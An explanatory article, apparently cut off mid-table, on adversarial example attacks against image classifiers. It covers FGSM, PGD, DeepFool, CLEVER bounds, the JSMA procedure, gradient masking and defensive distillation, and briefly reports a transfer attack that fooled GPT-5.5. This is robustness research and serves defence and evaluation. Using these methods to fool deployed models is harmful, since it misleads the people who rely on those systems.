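# Computational cost and transferability of adversarial example attacks

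## What an adversarial attack does and how its cost is counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a trained machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. A person might still see a panda in the altered version, while the model labels it a gibbon. Researchers had built such inputs against spam filters by 2004, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, and in 2013 two groups independently showed how to find them for neural networks. Many adversarial examples also fool models that were not used to create them, including models with a different design and different training data. Researchers call this transfer, and it lets an attacker target a system whose inner workings are secret.

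The quickest methods for making adversarial examples, or attacks, need a single gradient computation, while others need thousands, or thousands of calls to somebody else's system. Attacks that use more computation do not always transfer better to other models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) describes an attack on models that handle images and text together. It took half the computing time of the previous best method and 60% of the peak graphics memory, yet did better against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (45.16% versus 19.57%). Both methods built their examples on ALBEF, an open model.

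### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which users read as probabilities. The class with the highest number becomes the label.

Training also needs a loss, L(f(x), y), which measures how badly the model's output f(x) fits the true label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. To train the model, a developer differentiates the loss with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them to reduce it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input instead. This gives the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which contains, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that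 value increased.

### Measuring a small change

Suppose an image has three by three grey pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). One attacker brightens a single pixel by 0.6. Another shifts all nine pixels by 0.2. Which change is larger depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the perturbation:

| Norm | What it measures | One pixel by 0.6 | Nine pixels by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
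| L0 | number of values changed | 1 | 9 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line distance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L∞ | largest change to any value | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The L2 entry for the second attacker is the square root of 9 × 0.2², which is again 0.6. An attack designed for one norm can look poor when measured in another. The saliency-map attack selects a few pixels and changes them heavily, so it belongs to L0. Most common gradient attacks work in L∞.

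Conventions vary even within a norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. Other L0 attacks count each value separately, so the same picture can have an L0 distance up to three times as large. Papers usually give L∞ limits as fractions of 255 because ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

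None of these norms accurately measures what people notice or what real attackers do. NIST cites a commercial phishing-page detector for which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that the norms are a highly limited model of the threat, but argue that a system which fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

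### Two problems, two goals, three kinds of access

Attacks solve one of two optimisation problems. The smallest-change problem is

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ such that the label of x′ is wrong,

and its solution is the minimal perturbation. The fixed-budget problem is

maximise L(f(x′), y) such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the perturbation budget. In both, the pixels of x′ must stay within the valid range.

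Solving either problem exactly is usually intractable for a neural network. If an attack finds a wrong label at distance 0.6, the minimal perturbation is at most 0.6 but may be smaller, and a failed attack doesn't rule out an adversarial example. L-BFGS, an early smallest-change attack from 2013 named after the optimiser it uses, instead minimised a weighted sum of the distance and the loss, repeating the whole optimisation for different weights. This repetition is one reason smallest-change attacks tend to be slow.

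A fixed-budget attack can also search for small perturbations if it is rerun with smaller and smaller ε until it stops working, though the reruns require extra computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this when it compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, and some fixed-budget attacks ranked among the best at finding small perturbations.

An untargeted attack tries to make the model output any wrong label, usually by increasing the loss for the true label. A targeted attack tries to make it output a particular class t, chosen by the attacker, by reducing the loss for t. Targeted attacks are harder and usually get more computation. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of transfer methods, allows 10 steps for an untargeted attack and 300 for a targeted one. Comparing how much computation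 different methods need is therefore misleading if the comparison mixes the two goals.

The attacker's access to the victim model, the one they ultimately want to fool, matters as much. A white-box attacker has the victim's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker has neither and can use a transfer-based or query-based attack instead. A transfer-based attack runs a white-box attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker has full access to, and relies on the result also fooling the victim. A query-based attack sends trial inputs to the victim and uses its outputs to improve the next trial. Some victims return a score for every class, while others return only a label, which gives the attacker much less information. According to NIST, recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

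### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It is a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry. With ε = 0.1, every pixel of the small grey image moves up or down by 0.1, whether its gradient was large or tiny. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change within that L∞ limit could raise it more. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, these small changes add up to shift the score by εmn, although no input moves by more than ε.

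On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with an ε of 0.25 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a neural network 89.4%. An ε this large is tolerable only because the digits are nearly black and white. FGSM always uses the full ε. As Carlini and Wagner stress, it was designed for speed and does not try to find the minimal perturbation.

Real networks are not straight-line functions, so the gradient at the original image goes stale as the image moves. Projected gradient descent, PGD, recomputes it after each of many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

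xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the nearest edge of the allowed range. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04. If its gradient stays positive, it goes to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.62, which the projection reduces to 0.60. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step lowers the pixel to 0.56, a correction FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step.

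Mądry and colleagues start each run at a random point within the budget. The version that starts at the original image is called I-FGSM or the Basic Iterative Method, and Carlini and colleagues consider it nearly the same attack.

On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss leveled off after a small number of PGD steps. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset, and the runs ended at very similar losses. More steps or restarts would have gained little against those models, but they might have helped against a different one.

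### What there is to count

A forward pass runs an input through the model to get its logits and loss. A backward pass then works from the loss back to the input, multiplying derivatives one layer at a time. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), each backward step takes as much computation as the matching forward step, up to a constant factor, and needs the values that the forward pass computed at that step. Computing a gradient therefore takes memory as well as arithmetic.

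If a function takes T elementary operations to evaluate, computing its value and entire gradient takes at most C · T operations. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) sets out the proof that C depends neither on the function nor on how many inputs it has. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so an attacker without gradients who nudged each value in turn would need more than 150,000 forward passes to estimate the gradient that one backward pass computes.

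The constant is small for neural networks. *The dark side of the forces* (2024), a paper on models of atoms, derives it from matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation. For each multiplication in the forward pass, a full backward pass does two, one to get derivatives for the layer's inputs and one for its weights. An attacker doesn't need the weight derivatives and can skip them. The backward pass then takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass in a simple network, and as much as one to two forward passes in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A PGD step consists of one forward and one backward pass, so it takes about as much arithmetic as two to three forward passes.

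For ten steps on one image the bill looks like this:

| Cost | 10-step PGD, one image |
|---|---|
| Forward passes | 10, plus 1 to check the result |
| Backward passes | 10 |
| Total arithmetic | roughly 20 to 30 forward passes' worth |
| Memory | stored values of one forward pass, however many steps |
| Queries to the victim model | none while building the image; 1 to submit it |
| One-off training | none with a ready-made model; otherwise a full training run |

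This takes very little time. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that a ten-step attack of the same family took 0.316 seconds on one graphics processor for a batch of 32 images, or about a hundredth of a second per image.

The table's entries can't be reduced to one number because they have no common unit. A pass through one model can take more computation than a pass through another. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that a backward pass through its defended model takes 5.4 times as much computation as one through the models it was compared with, so 800 passes on the defended model roughly match the 5,000 used on the others. The same number of passes on the same models can also take different amounts of time. In the CIFAR-10 runs by Cinà and colleagues, one library's PGD and another library's Basic Iterative Method each used about 1,000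 forward and 990 backward passes, but they took 282 and 692 seconds, respectively.

Step counts also leave out the extra passes needed for restarts and for a search over budgets, both of which multiply the total. Cinà and colleagues also found implementations that compute the gradients of two logits separately when one backward pass on their difference would be enough. They therefore cap the total number of passes, at 2,000 per image, rather than the number of steps. They call each pass a "query", but the word more often means one input sent to the victim model to read its answer. A query in that sense goes through someone else's system, where the owner can charge for it, limit it or log it, while backward passes on the attacker's own machine leave no such trace.

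The amount of one-off computation per image depends on how many images share it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey of attacks on agents that learn by trial and error, lists set-up separately, giving the number of preparation steps and the numbers of forward and backward passes in each. In *The Scissors Effect*, a preliminary measurement adds 76% to the running time if the attacker repeats it for each batch of 32 images, but 5% if the attacker does it once, on 50 images, and spreads the time over 1,000.

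### Success rate and transfer rate

The success rate is the share of attacked inputs that fool the model the attacker used to build them. The transfer rate is the share that fool a model the attack never used. Either rate can be much higher than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues hardened a second MNIST network by training it on correctly labeled adversarial examples. FGSM examples built on the hardened network fooled it only 17.9% of the time but fooled the original network 40.9% of the time.

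Papers often use "attack success rate" for both success on the surrogate and success on the victim, so a reader who wants to know about transfer may be looking at the surrogate's figure. Wang and colleagues use the term for misclassification by the victim, but their main table of gradient attacks includes the surrogate as a column and counts it in the average. For I-FGSM, the success rate on the surrogate is 99.6% and the printed average is 27.7%. Without the surrogate, the average over the twelve victims is 21.7%.

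Studies also use different denominators when they measure transfer. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" as the share of examples that fool the victim among those that already fooled the surrogate. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images and 600 of them fool the surrogate. If 300 of those 600 and 40 of the other 400 fool the victim, the fooling rate is 50%, while the transfer rate over all attacked images is 34%.

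Papers also differ in how they treat images that the victim would have got wrong without an attack. Some leave them out. Others count them as successes, which, as *SoK* (2024) points out, rewards attacking a model that was already poor. *SoK* proposes measuring the error on unaltered inputs and treating it as the floor. A success rate also depends on the norm, the budget and any limit on queries. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, cites reported success rates of 92.2% and 100% for two attacks against the same ImageNet classifier. The original papers assumed different limits on the attacker, so the higher rate doesn't mean the attack is stronger.

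## Model sensitivity and the size of the smallest perturbation

The size of the smallest perturbation that changes an input's label depends on the margin, which is the current label's lead over the others, and the model's sensitivity, which is how quickly that lead shrinks as the input changes. The input gradient measures sensitivity locally. Margin and sensitivity give the size of the smallest perturbation exactly for a linear classifier but only an estimate for a deep network, and several defences have looked strong because that estimate was wrong.

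### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Take a classifier with two labels and one score, f(x) = w · x + b, where w holds a weight for each pixel and b is a constant. The sign of the score decides the label, so the margin is |f(x)|. A perturbation r changes the score by w · r. The attacker needs that change to cancel the margin while r stays small. Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can do:

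|w · r| ≤ (dual norm of w) × (norm of r)

If the attacker measures r in the Lp norm, the dual norm is Lq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some perturbation always reaches the limit, so the minimal perturbation has size

margin ÷ dual norm of w.

The dual of L∞ is L1, the sum of the absolute weights, because an L∞ attacker can move every pixel at once and gain something from each weight. L2 is its own dual. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest perturbation for both norms. In L2 it runs along w to the nearest point of the decision boundary, and in L∞ it is an FGSM step with ε just large enough to reach the boundary.

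L0 isn't a true norm and has no dual. If pixel values could change without limit, changing one pixel would always be enough to change the classification. If each value can change by at most 1, the attacker changes the pixels with the largest weights first and stops when those weights add up to more than the margin.

An MNIST digit has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784. Let every weight be 0.1 in size and the margin 3.92. The absolute weights sum to 78.4, so the L∞ distance is 3.92 ÷ 78.4 = 0.05. The L2 norm of the weights is √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8, which gives an L2 distance of 1.4. Moving one pixel by 1 changes the score by 0.1, so 39 pixels fall just short and the attacker needs 40. The table compares this classifier with two others that have the same margin:

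| Weights | L∞ distance | L2 distance | Pixels to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 of size 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 40 |
| 784 of size 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.7 | 20 |
| 10 of size 1.0, the rest 0 | 0.392 | 1.24 | 4 |

The pixel counts assume that each pixel can change by 1 in the direction that helps the attacker. A black pixel can only get brighter, so on a real digit the attacker may need to change more pixels.

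In a linear classifier, doubling the weights while holding the margin fixed halves the distance from each input to the decision boundary. Doubling both the weights and the bias b also doubles the margin, so the distances stay the same. A large gradient therefore doesn't by itself make a model easy to fool.

With ten large weights, the attacker changes a tenth as many pixels but needs nearly eight times the L∞ budget. The L2 distance hardly changes. L0 attacks, such as the saliency-map attack, work best when a model's sensitivity is concentrated in a few inputs, while FGSM and PGD work best when it is spread over many.

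With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margin, the gap between its score and the current label's, and its own weight difference from that label. The smallest perturbation that changes the label leads to the rival with the lowest ratio of margin to the dual norm of the weight difference, which may not be the runner-up. For example, a runner-up that trails by 1 point with a dual norm of 2 is 0.5 away, while a class that trails by 2 points with a dual norm of 8 is only 0.25 away. A targeted attacker can't switch to a nearer class, which is one reason targeted attacks need larger perturbations.

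### Networks and DeepFool

For a deep network, the gradient of the score difference takes the place of a linear classifier's weights. If g(x) is the current label's logit minus a rival's, the first-order estimate of the distance from x to the boundary between the two labels is g(x) divided by the dual norm of ∇g(x). This estimate assumes that g is linear between x and the boundary.

A linear approximation is often fair for logits. Carlini and Wagner took 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the target class's logit along the straight line from each image to its adversarial example. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, but the softmax probability followed an S-shaped curve that was nearly flat around the original image. A linear estimate of the smallest perturbation can therefore be far too large if it is based on probabilities.

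Estimates based on logits can also be wrong. If a model has a single input and its margin is g(x) = 4 − x², then at x = 1 the margin is 3 and the slope has size 2. Dividing the margin by the slope gives an estimated smallest perturbation of 1.5. The label actually changes at x = 2, a distance of 1, because the slope gets steeper between the two points.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' DeepFool attack repeats the estimate until the label changes. At each step, it computes a gradient for every class at the current point, treats the network as linear, and jumps to the nearest boundary of that linear version. At the end it lengthens the total perturbation by 2%, since the jumps can converge on the boundary without crossing it. In the one-input example, the first jump lands at x = 2.5 and the attack stops there, with a perturbation about one and a half times the minimal one. Moosavi-Dezfooli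 and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool was a large improvement when it came out. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm and took 0.8 seconds each, while FGSM's averaged 4.7% and took 0.08 seconds. On one CIFAR-10 network, L-BFGS took over 50 seconds to find perturbations slightly larger than those DeepFool found in 1.1 seconds.

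The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which is an L∞ attack and had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the model on 90% of them. When the same team measured both attacks in L∞ on four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were only two to three times as large as the other attack's.

Slower attacks have since found much smaller perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack had an average L2 size of 0.17 when the attack tried every wrong class and kept the smallest result, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. They report that their L2 and L∞ attacks typically take 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones.

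The AttackBench comparison by Cinà and colleagues scores attacks by "optimality", which measures how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. An attack that matches the smallest perturbation on every image scores 100%. Across five CIFAR-10 models, four of them defended, the best L2 attack, DDN, scored 92.9%, while the DeepFool implementations among the lowest-ranked attacks scored between 32% and 47%. But DDN used about 2,000 passes and 278 seconds, compared with about 510 passes and 21 seconds for one of those DeepFool implementations.

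### Lower bounds and CLEVER

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Guaranteeing that no adversarial example lies within some distance requires a lower bound, which is much harder to compute. Exact verification of a network with only a few hundred neurons can take hours for a single input, according to *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018).

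An approach that needs less computation uses the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of g in a region. If the slope never exceeds L within a distance R of x, the margin can't fall to zero there in a distance shorter than g(x)/L, so the minimal perturbation is at least the smaller of g(x)/L and R. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* for every Lp norm with p of at least 1, again measuring the gradient with the dual norm. In the one-input example, the steepest slope within a distance of 1 is 4, so the lower bound is 0.75. The true distance is 1, and DeepFool's answer is about 1.5.

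L is hard to find. Multiplying together a constant for each layer gives a valid L, but usually one so large that the bound is very loose. The same team's method, CLEVER, estimates L from samples. It computes gradients at random points near the image and keeps the largest from each batch. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that CLEVER then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and takes the distribution's finite upper end, an estimate of the steepest slope in the region, as L.

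Estimating a CLEVER score takes far more computation than most attacks. For a small CIFAR-10 network, Weng and colleagues sampled 100 batches of 200 points, or 20,000 gradients per image and target class. With the least likely class as the target, the average CLEVER score was 0.057, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average perturbation of 0.310. Even if the estimate is sound, the average minimal perturbation could be anywhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about five. For a 121-layer network on ImageNet, the figures were closer, at 0.447 and 0.661.

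A second-order version also allows for curvature. If γ is the margin, b the size of the gradient at x and a the largest curvature nearby, its bound is

(−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) ÷ a.

In the one-input example, γ = 3, b = 2 and a = 2, and the formula gives the exact answer, 1, because g is quadratic. On the CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was the higher of the two for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but only 24% when the target was a random class.

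Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network to round each pixel up to the next of 255 levels. The network works as before, apart from a slight loss of precision. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are all zero and CLEVER estimates that no perturbation can change the output.

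CLEVER's theory requires a Lipschitz-continuous function, and a staircase function is not Lipschitz-continuous. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep, very narrow ramp, which meets the requirement while random samples still almost never land on a ramp. He adds that rounding inside a computer can have the same effect, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is for designers who know how their own model works and can therefore skip the staircase when computing gradients, since its output nearly equals its input. They tested this on the ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing that block gradients, cutting each colour to 3 bits and JPEG compression. The scores fell slightly rather than rising. This approach handles the staircase only because the designer knows it is there, so it doesn't help someone whose gradients have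 vanished for a reason they haven't noticed.

### Existence, search and transfer

The staircase is an example of gradient masking, which Goodfellow defines as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to attacks, for instance by making it tiny, noisy or wrong in direction. The adversarial perturbation is still there, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out, so the defence only exploits a weakness in some attacks. Three claims about a model are easy to confuse here:

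- A small perturbation exists that changes the model's label.
- A gradient method can find one cheaply.
- The perturbation that it finds also fools other models.

Whether a small adversarial perturbation exists depends only on where the decision boundary is. Finding one with little computation also requires a gradient that leads to the boundary. The staircase function removes that gradient but barely moves the boundary. An attacker can get around this by attacking a copy of the network without the staircase and submitting the result to the original.

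A minimal perturbation may not transfer to another model, because it stops just past the surrogate's boundary and the victim has its own. If the victim's boundary is 5% further away in that direction, the victim still gives the right label. An attacker who wants transfer therefore has a reason to go further than the minimum, though a more sensitive victim requires a smaller perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's attack controls this with κ, the margin by which the target's logit must exceed every other logit before the attack stops optimizing for a larger one.

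### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of gradient masking began as an attempt to reduce sensitivity. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues divided every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The researchers trained one network at a high T, then used its probabilities for the training images as labels to train a second network of the same design, again at a high T. After training, the second network runs at T = 1.

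Defensive distillation reportedly reduced the success rate of a saliency-map attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. With the right temperature, the model's sensitivity to its input fell by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and the average number of input features that an attacker had to change rose by 790% on one network and 556% on the other.

Papernot and colleagues show that each derivative of the softmax output contains a factor of 1/T, so a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive. But their derivation holds the logits fixed, while training changes them. To give the same probabilities at T = 10 as at T = 1, a network needs logits ten times as large. With two classes whose logits differ by 7, the slope of the probability at T = 1 is about e⁻⁷, or 0.0009. A network trained at T = 10 to give the same probabilities has a logit difference of 70. When T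 is reset to 1, the slope is about e⁻⁷⁰, or 4 × 10⁻³¹.

The linear formula shows why this needn't protect anything. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the margin and the gradient by ten, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. The gradient vanishes only for an attacker who differentiates the probabilities, as the original test did. Carlini and Wagner confirmed with the researchers who ran that test that they had applied the saliency-map attack to the softmax outputs of the distilled networks, not to the logits. L-BFGS and DeepFool also failed on these networks because of the softmax gradient.

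Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the logits, found adversarial examples for 100% of images on the distilled networks under the L0, L2 and L∞ distance metrics. Examples they built on an undefended network, with κ set for high confidence, also transferred to the distilled one.

Distillation moved the boundary a little, but far less than one would expect from its gradients. With a randomly chosen target class, the average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The average number of pixels changed rose by less than 20%, from 16 to 19 on MNIST and from 13 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Weng and colleagues also found better CLEVER scores for distilled networks.

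### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains a model on correctly labeled adversarial examples, increases the size of the smallest perturbation needed to fool the model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their networks for five extra rounds on DeepFool examples. The average minimal perturbation, as measured with DeepFool, grew by about 50% on MNIST and about 40% on one CIFAR-10 network. Because DeepFool was used both to generate the training examples and to measure the result, this is weak evidence on its own.

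Training on FGSM examples sometimes made the networks easier to fool, and it raised the CIFAR-10 network's test error from 11.5% to 21.2%. The team attributed this to FGSM's perturbations being too large. Robustness also fell when they doubled or tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training on them.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* cites earlier work showing that training on single-step attacks has a degenerate solution, in which a linear function no longer approximates the model's loss reliably. One gradient step then misses adversarial examples that still exist, so the training can produce gradient masking instead of robustness.

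Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They ran combinations of minimal-norm attacks on 30 defended models, including a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's laboratory that was trained against L∞ attacks. With 12,000 passes per image, the attacks found no adversarial example within 8/255, or about 0.031, for 51.5% of images. On Carlini and Wagner's undefended CIFAR-10 network, every image had an adversarial example, at an average L∞ distance of 0.0092 for the easiest target class. The 8/255 limit is more than three times that average, but the two networks differ in more than their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

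The protection is also specific to the norm. Another CIFAR-10 network, trained against L∞ attacks, kept the right label on 66.7% of images at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, but on only 7.8% at the usual L1 budget, which caps the sum of all the changes at 12. A network trained against attacks on a few pixels ranked first of 20 in L0 but classified no images correctly at the L∞ budget. The linear example shows the same pattern. Of the two classifiers with 0.1 and 1.0 weights, fooling the one with evenly spread weights requires changing more pixels but takes a smaller L∞ change.

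### How close attacks get to the minimum

Scionis and colleagues also measured how much the search improves with extra computation. They started with seven minimal-norm attacks, each limited to 1,000 passes per run, and added restarts from random points and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. They then used a greedy procedure to build combinations for limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, at each stage adding whatever improved optimality most per extra pass. They chose the combinations on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13, with 1,000 images per model.

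These are the average optimality scores on the 13 test models (the L0 row averages the published figures for individual models):

| Norm | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| L2 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| L∞ | 99.3% | 99.6% |

A score of 100% means that an attack matched the best result from the whole set of attacks run at full length, so the true minimum perturbation could be smaller. All the attacks use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their method can't fairly assess a defence that masks gradients.

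Within those limits, tripling the computation gained about two percentage points in L0 and 0.3 in L∞. Scionis and colleagues suggest that L∞ gains least because so much earlier work on attacks and defences has focused on that norm.

An attack's implementation can matter far more. Cinà and colleagues ran two implementations of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on ImageNet models. In L2, one scored 95.9% and the other 36.2%. The stronger one used a ratio of logit differences as its loss, and the weaker one used cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner had already found cross-entropy a poor choice for minimal-norm attacks, because its gradient can be tiny at the original image and then grow very quickly as the image changes.

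## How the Jacobian saliency-map attack works

In a linear classifier, an attacker who wants to change as few pixels as possible starts with the pixels that have the largest weights. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so the attacker must estimate each pixel's influence from derivatives and update the estimate as the image changes. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced a targeted L0 attack that works this way, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It scores the pixels, turns the best two fully white, and repeats this with the remaining pixels until the network outputs the attacker's chosen class.

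JSMA is a white-box attack, though the attacker doesn't need the network's training data.

### A network with two inputs

Papernot and colleagues introduce the idea with a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two numbers between 0 and 1. The correct output is 1 if both inputs round to 1, and 0 otherwise.

When the inputs are 1 and 0.37, the network outputs 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. Raising the second input by 0.06, to 0.43, raises the output by 0.84, to 0.95. The network is now wrong, because 0.43 still rounds to 0 and so the correct answer is still 0.

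The derivative of the output with respect to the second input spikes sharply near these two points and is small wherever either input is close to 0. An attacker can use the derivative to see which inputs are close to a wrong answer and which number to change. A large change can still alter the answer where the derivative is small. At (1, 0), for example, raising the second input to 0.43 leads to the same wrong answer.

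### Scoring the pixels

A network that recognises ten digits has ten outputs, so each pixel has ten derivatives, one per output. The Jacobian is the table of these derivatives, with 7,840 entries for a 784-pixel image. FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the loss, which gives one number per pixel. The Jacobian keeps the classes separate, so the attacker can look for pixels that, when changed, raise the target class's output and lower the others.

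Let Zⱼ be the logit for class j and t the target class. For each pixel i, the attack needs two numbers:

αᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = the sum of ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over every class j other than t

The first is how fast the target's logit rises as the pixel gets brighter, and the second is how fast the other logits rise in total. The adversarial saliency map gives each pixel the score

S(x, t)[i] = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0,

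S(x, t)[i] = αᵢ · |βᵢ| otherwise.

The condition on αᵢ rejects pixels that would lower the target's logit, and the condition on βᵢ rejects pixels that would raise the other logits overall. Multiplying αᵢ by |βᵢ| favours pixels that substantially raise the target's logit and lower the others. A pixel with α = 3 and β = −3 scores 9, while one with α = 5.9 and β = −0.1 scores only 0.59.

To darken pixels, an attacker reverses both conditions, rejecting any pixel with αᵢ > 0 or βᵢ < 0, and scores the rest by |αᵢ| · βᵢ.

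### Why the attack changes two pixels at a time

Few single pixels meet both conditions. According to Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, the usual obstacle is the sum over the other classes. JSMA therefore adds up α and β for two pixels and applies the conditions to the totals, so that one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other. Papernot and colleagues give this example:

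| | α (target) | β (other classes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 0.1 | rejected, because β is positive |
| Pixel 2 | −0.5 | −6 | rejected, because α is negative |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | accepted, with a score of 26.55 |

The score for a pair adds the two pixels' separate derivatives, so it doesn't measure how the pixels interact, such as whether brightening one makes the other more influential.

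Carlini and Wagner report that JSMA's success "falls off dramatically" without pairs of pixels. Larger groups would allow more pixels to qualify, but 784 pixels already form 306,936 pairs, and the number of combinations is a large part of why the attack is slow.

### The full procedure

JSMA starts from the original image, with every pixel available to change, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
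2. Find the available pair with the highest score among those that meet both conditions.
3. Add θ to both pixels. With θ = 1, both become fully white, whatever their value was before.
4. Remove from the search any pixel that has reached 0 or 1.
5. Stop if the network now outputs the target class, if the attack has reached its limit on changed pixels, or if no pixels are left.

The attacker sets the limit, Υ, as a percentage of the image's pixels. Since each round changes two pixels, a 784-pixel image allows at most 784 × Υ/200 rounds, rounded down. In the main experiment Υ was 14.5%, which gives 56 rounds, or 112 pixels.

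Papernot and colleagues chose a step size of θ = 1 because smaller steps changed more pixels, though smaller steps also reduce the L2 distance. Wiyatno and Xu tried steps of 0.1, with no pixel changing by more than 0.5, in a variant of JSMA that can brighten or darken pixels and doesn't need a fixed target. On MNIST, the average L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71, while the number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5.

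The procedure is greedy. It never undoes a change or checks whether one helped before making the next. This is risky because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, while turning a black pixel white is the largest change possible.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which introduces a newer L0 attack, measured how well derivatives predict the effect of changing one whole pixel. On images partway through an attack, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in the margin was only 0.10 to 0.28 for nine CIFAR-10 models from a public collection of defended models, −0.09 for a standard CIFAR-10 model, and −0.21 to 0.04 for five ImageNet models.

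JSMA depends on the same kind of prediction, though these figures don't test it directly because its score is a product of two sums of derivatives. The newer attack keeps a change only if the loss improves. When the researchers made it accept every change, as JSMA does, its failure rate on the images rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points.

### Logits or probabilities

The formulas above use logits, as the original MNIST experiment did. Papernot and colleagues found that derivatives taken after the softmax were too extreme to give accurate saliency maps. Carlini and Wagner computed one loss from the softmax output and found that its gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example.

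Using probabilities instead of logits makes the two conditions equivalent. Probabilities sum to one, so if the target's probability rises, the others must fall by the same total, which makes βᵢ equal to −αᵢ. The score then becomes αᵢ², and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest positive derivatives. Logits have no fixed sum, so with them both conditions are needed.

On undefended networks, however, logits aren't always better. In each of these tests the attack had no limit on the number of changes and fooled the network every time:

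| Test | Average L0 distance with probabilities | With logits |
|---|---|---|
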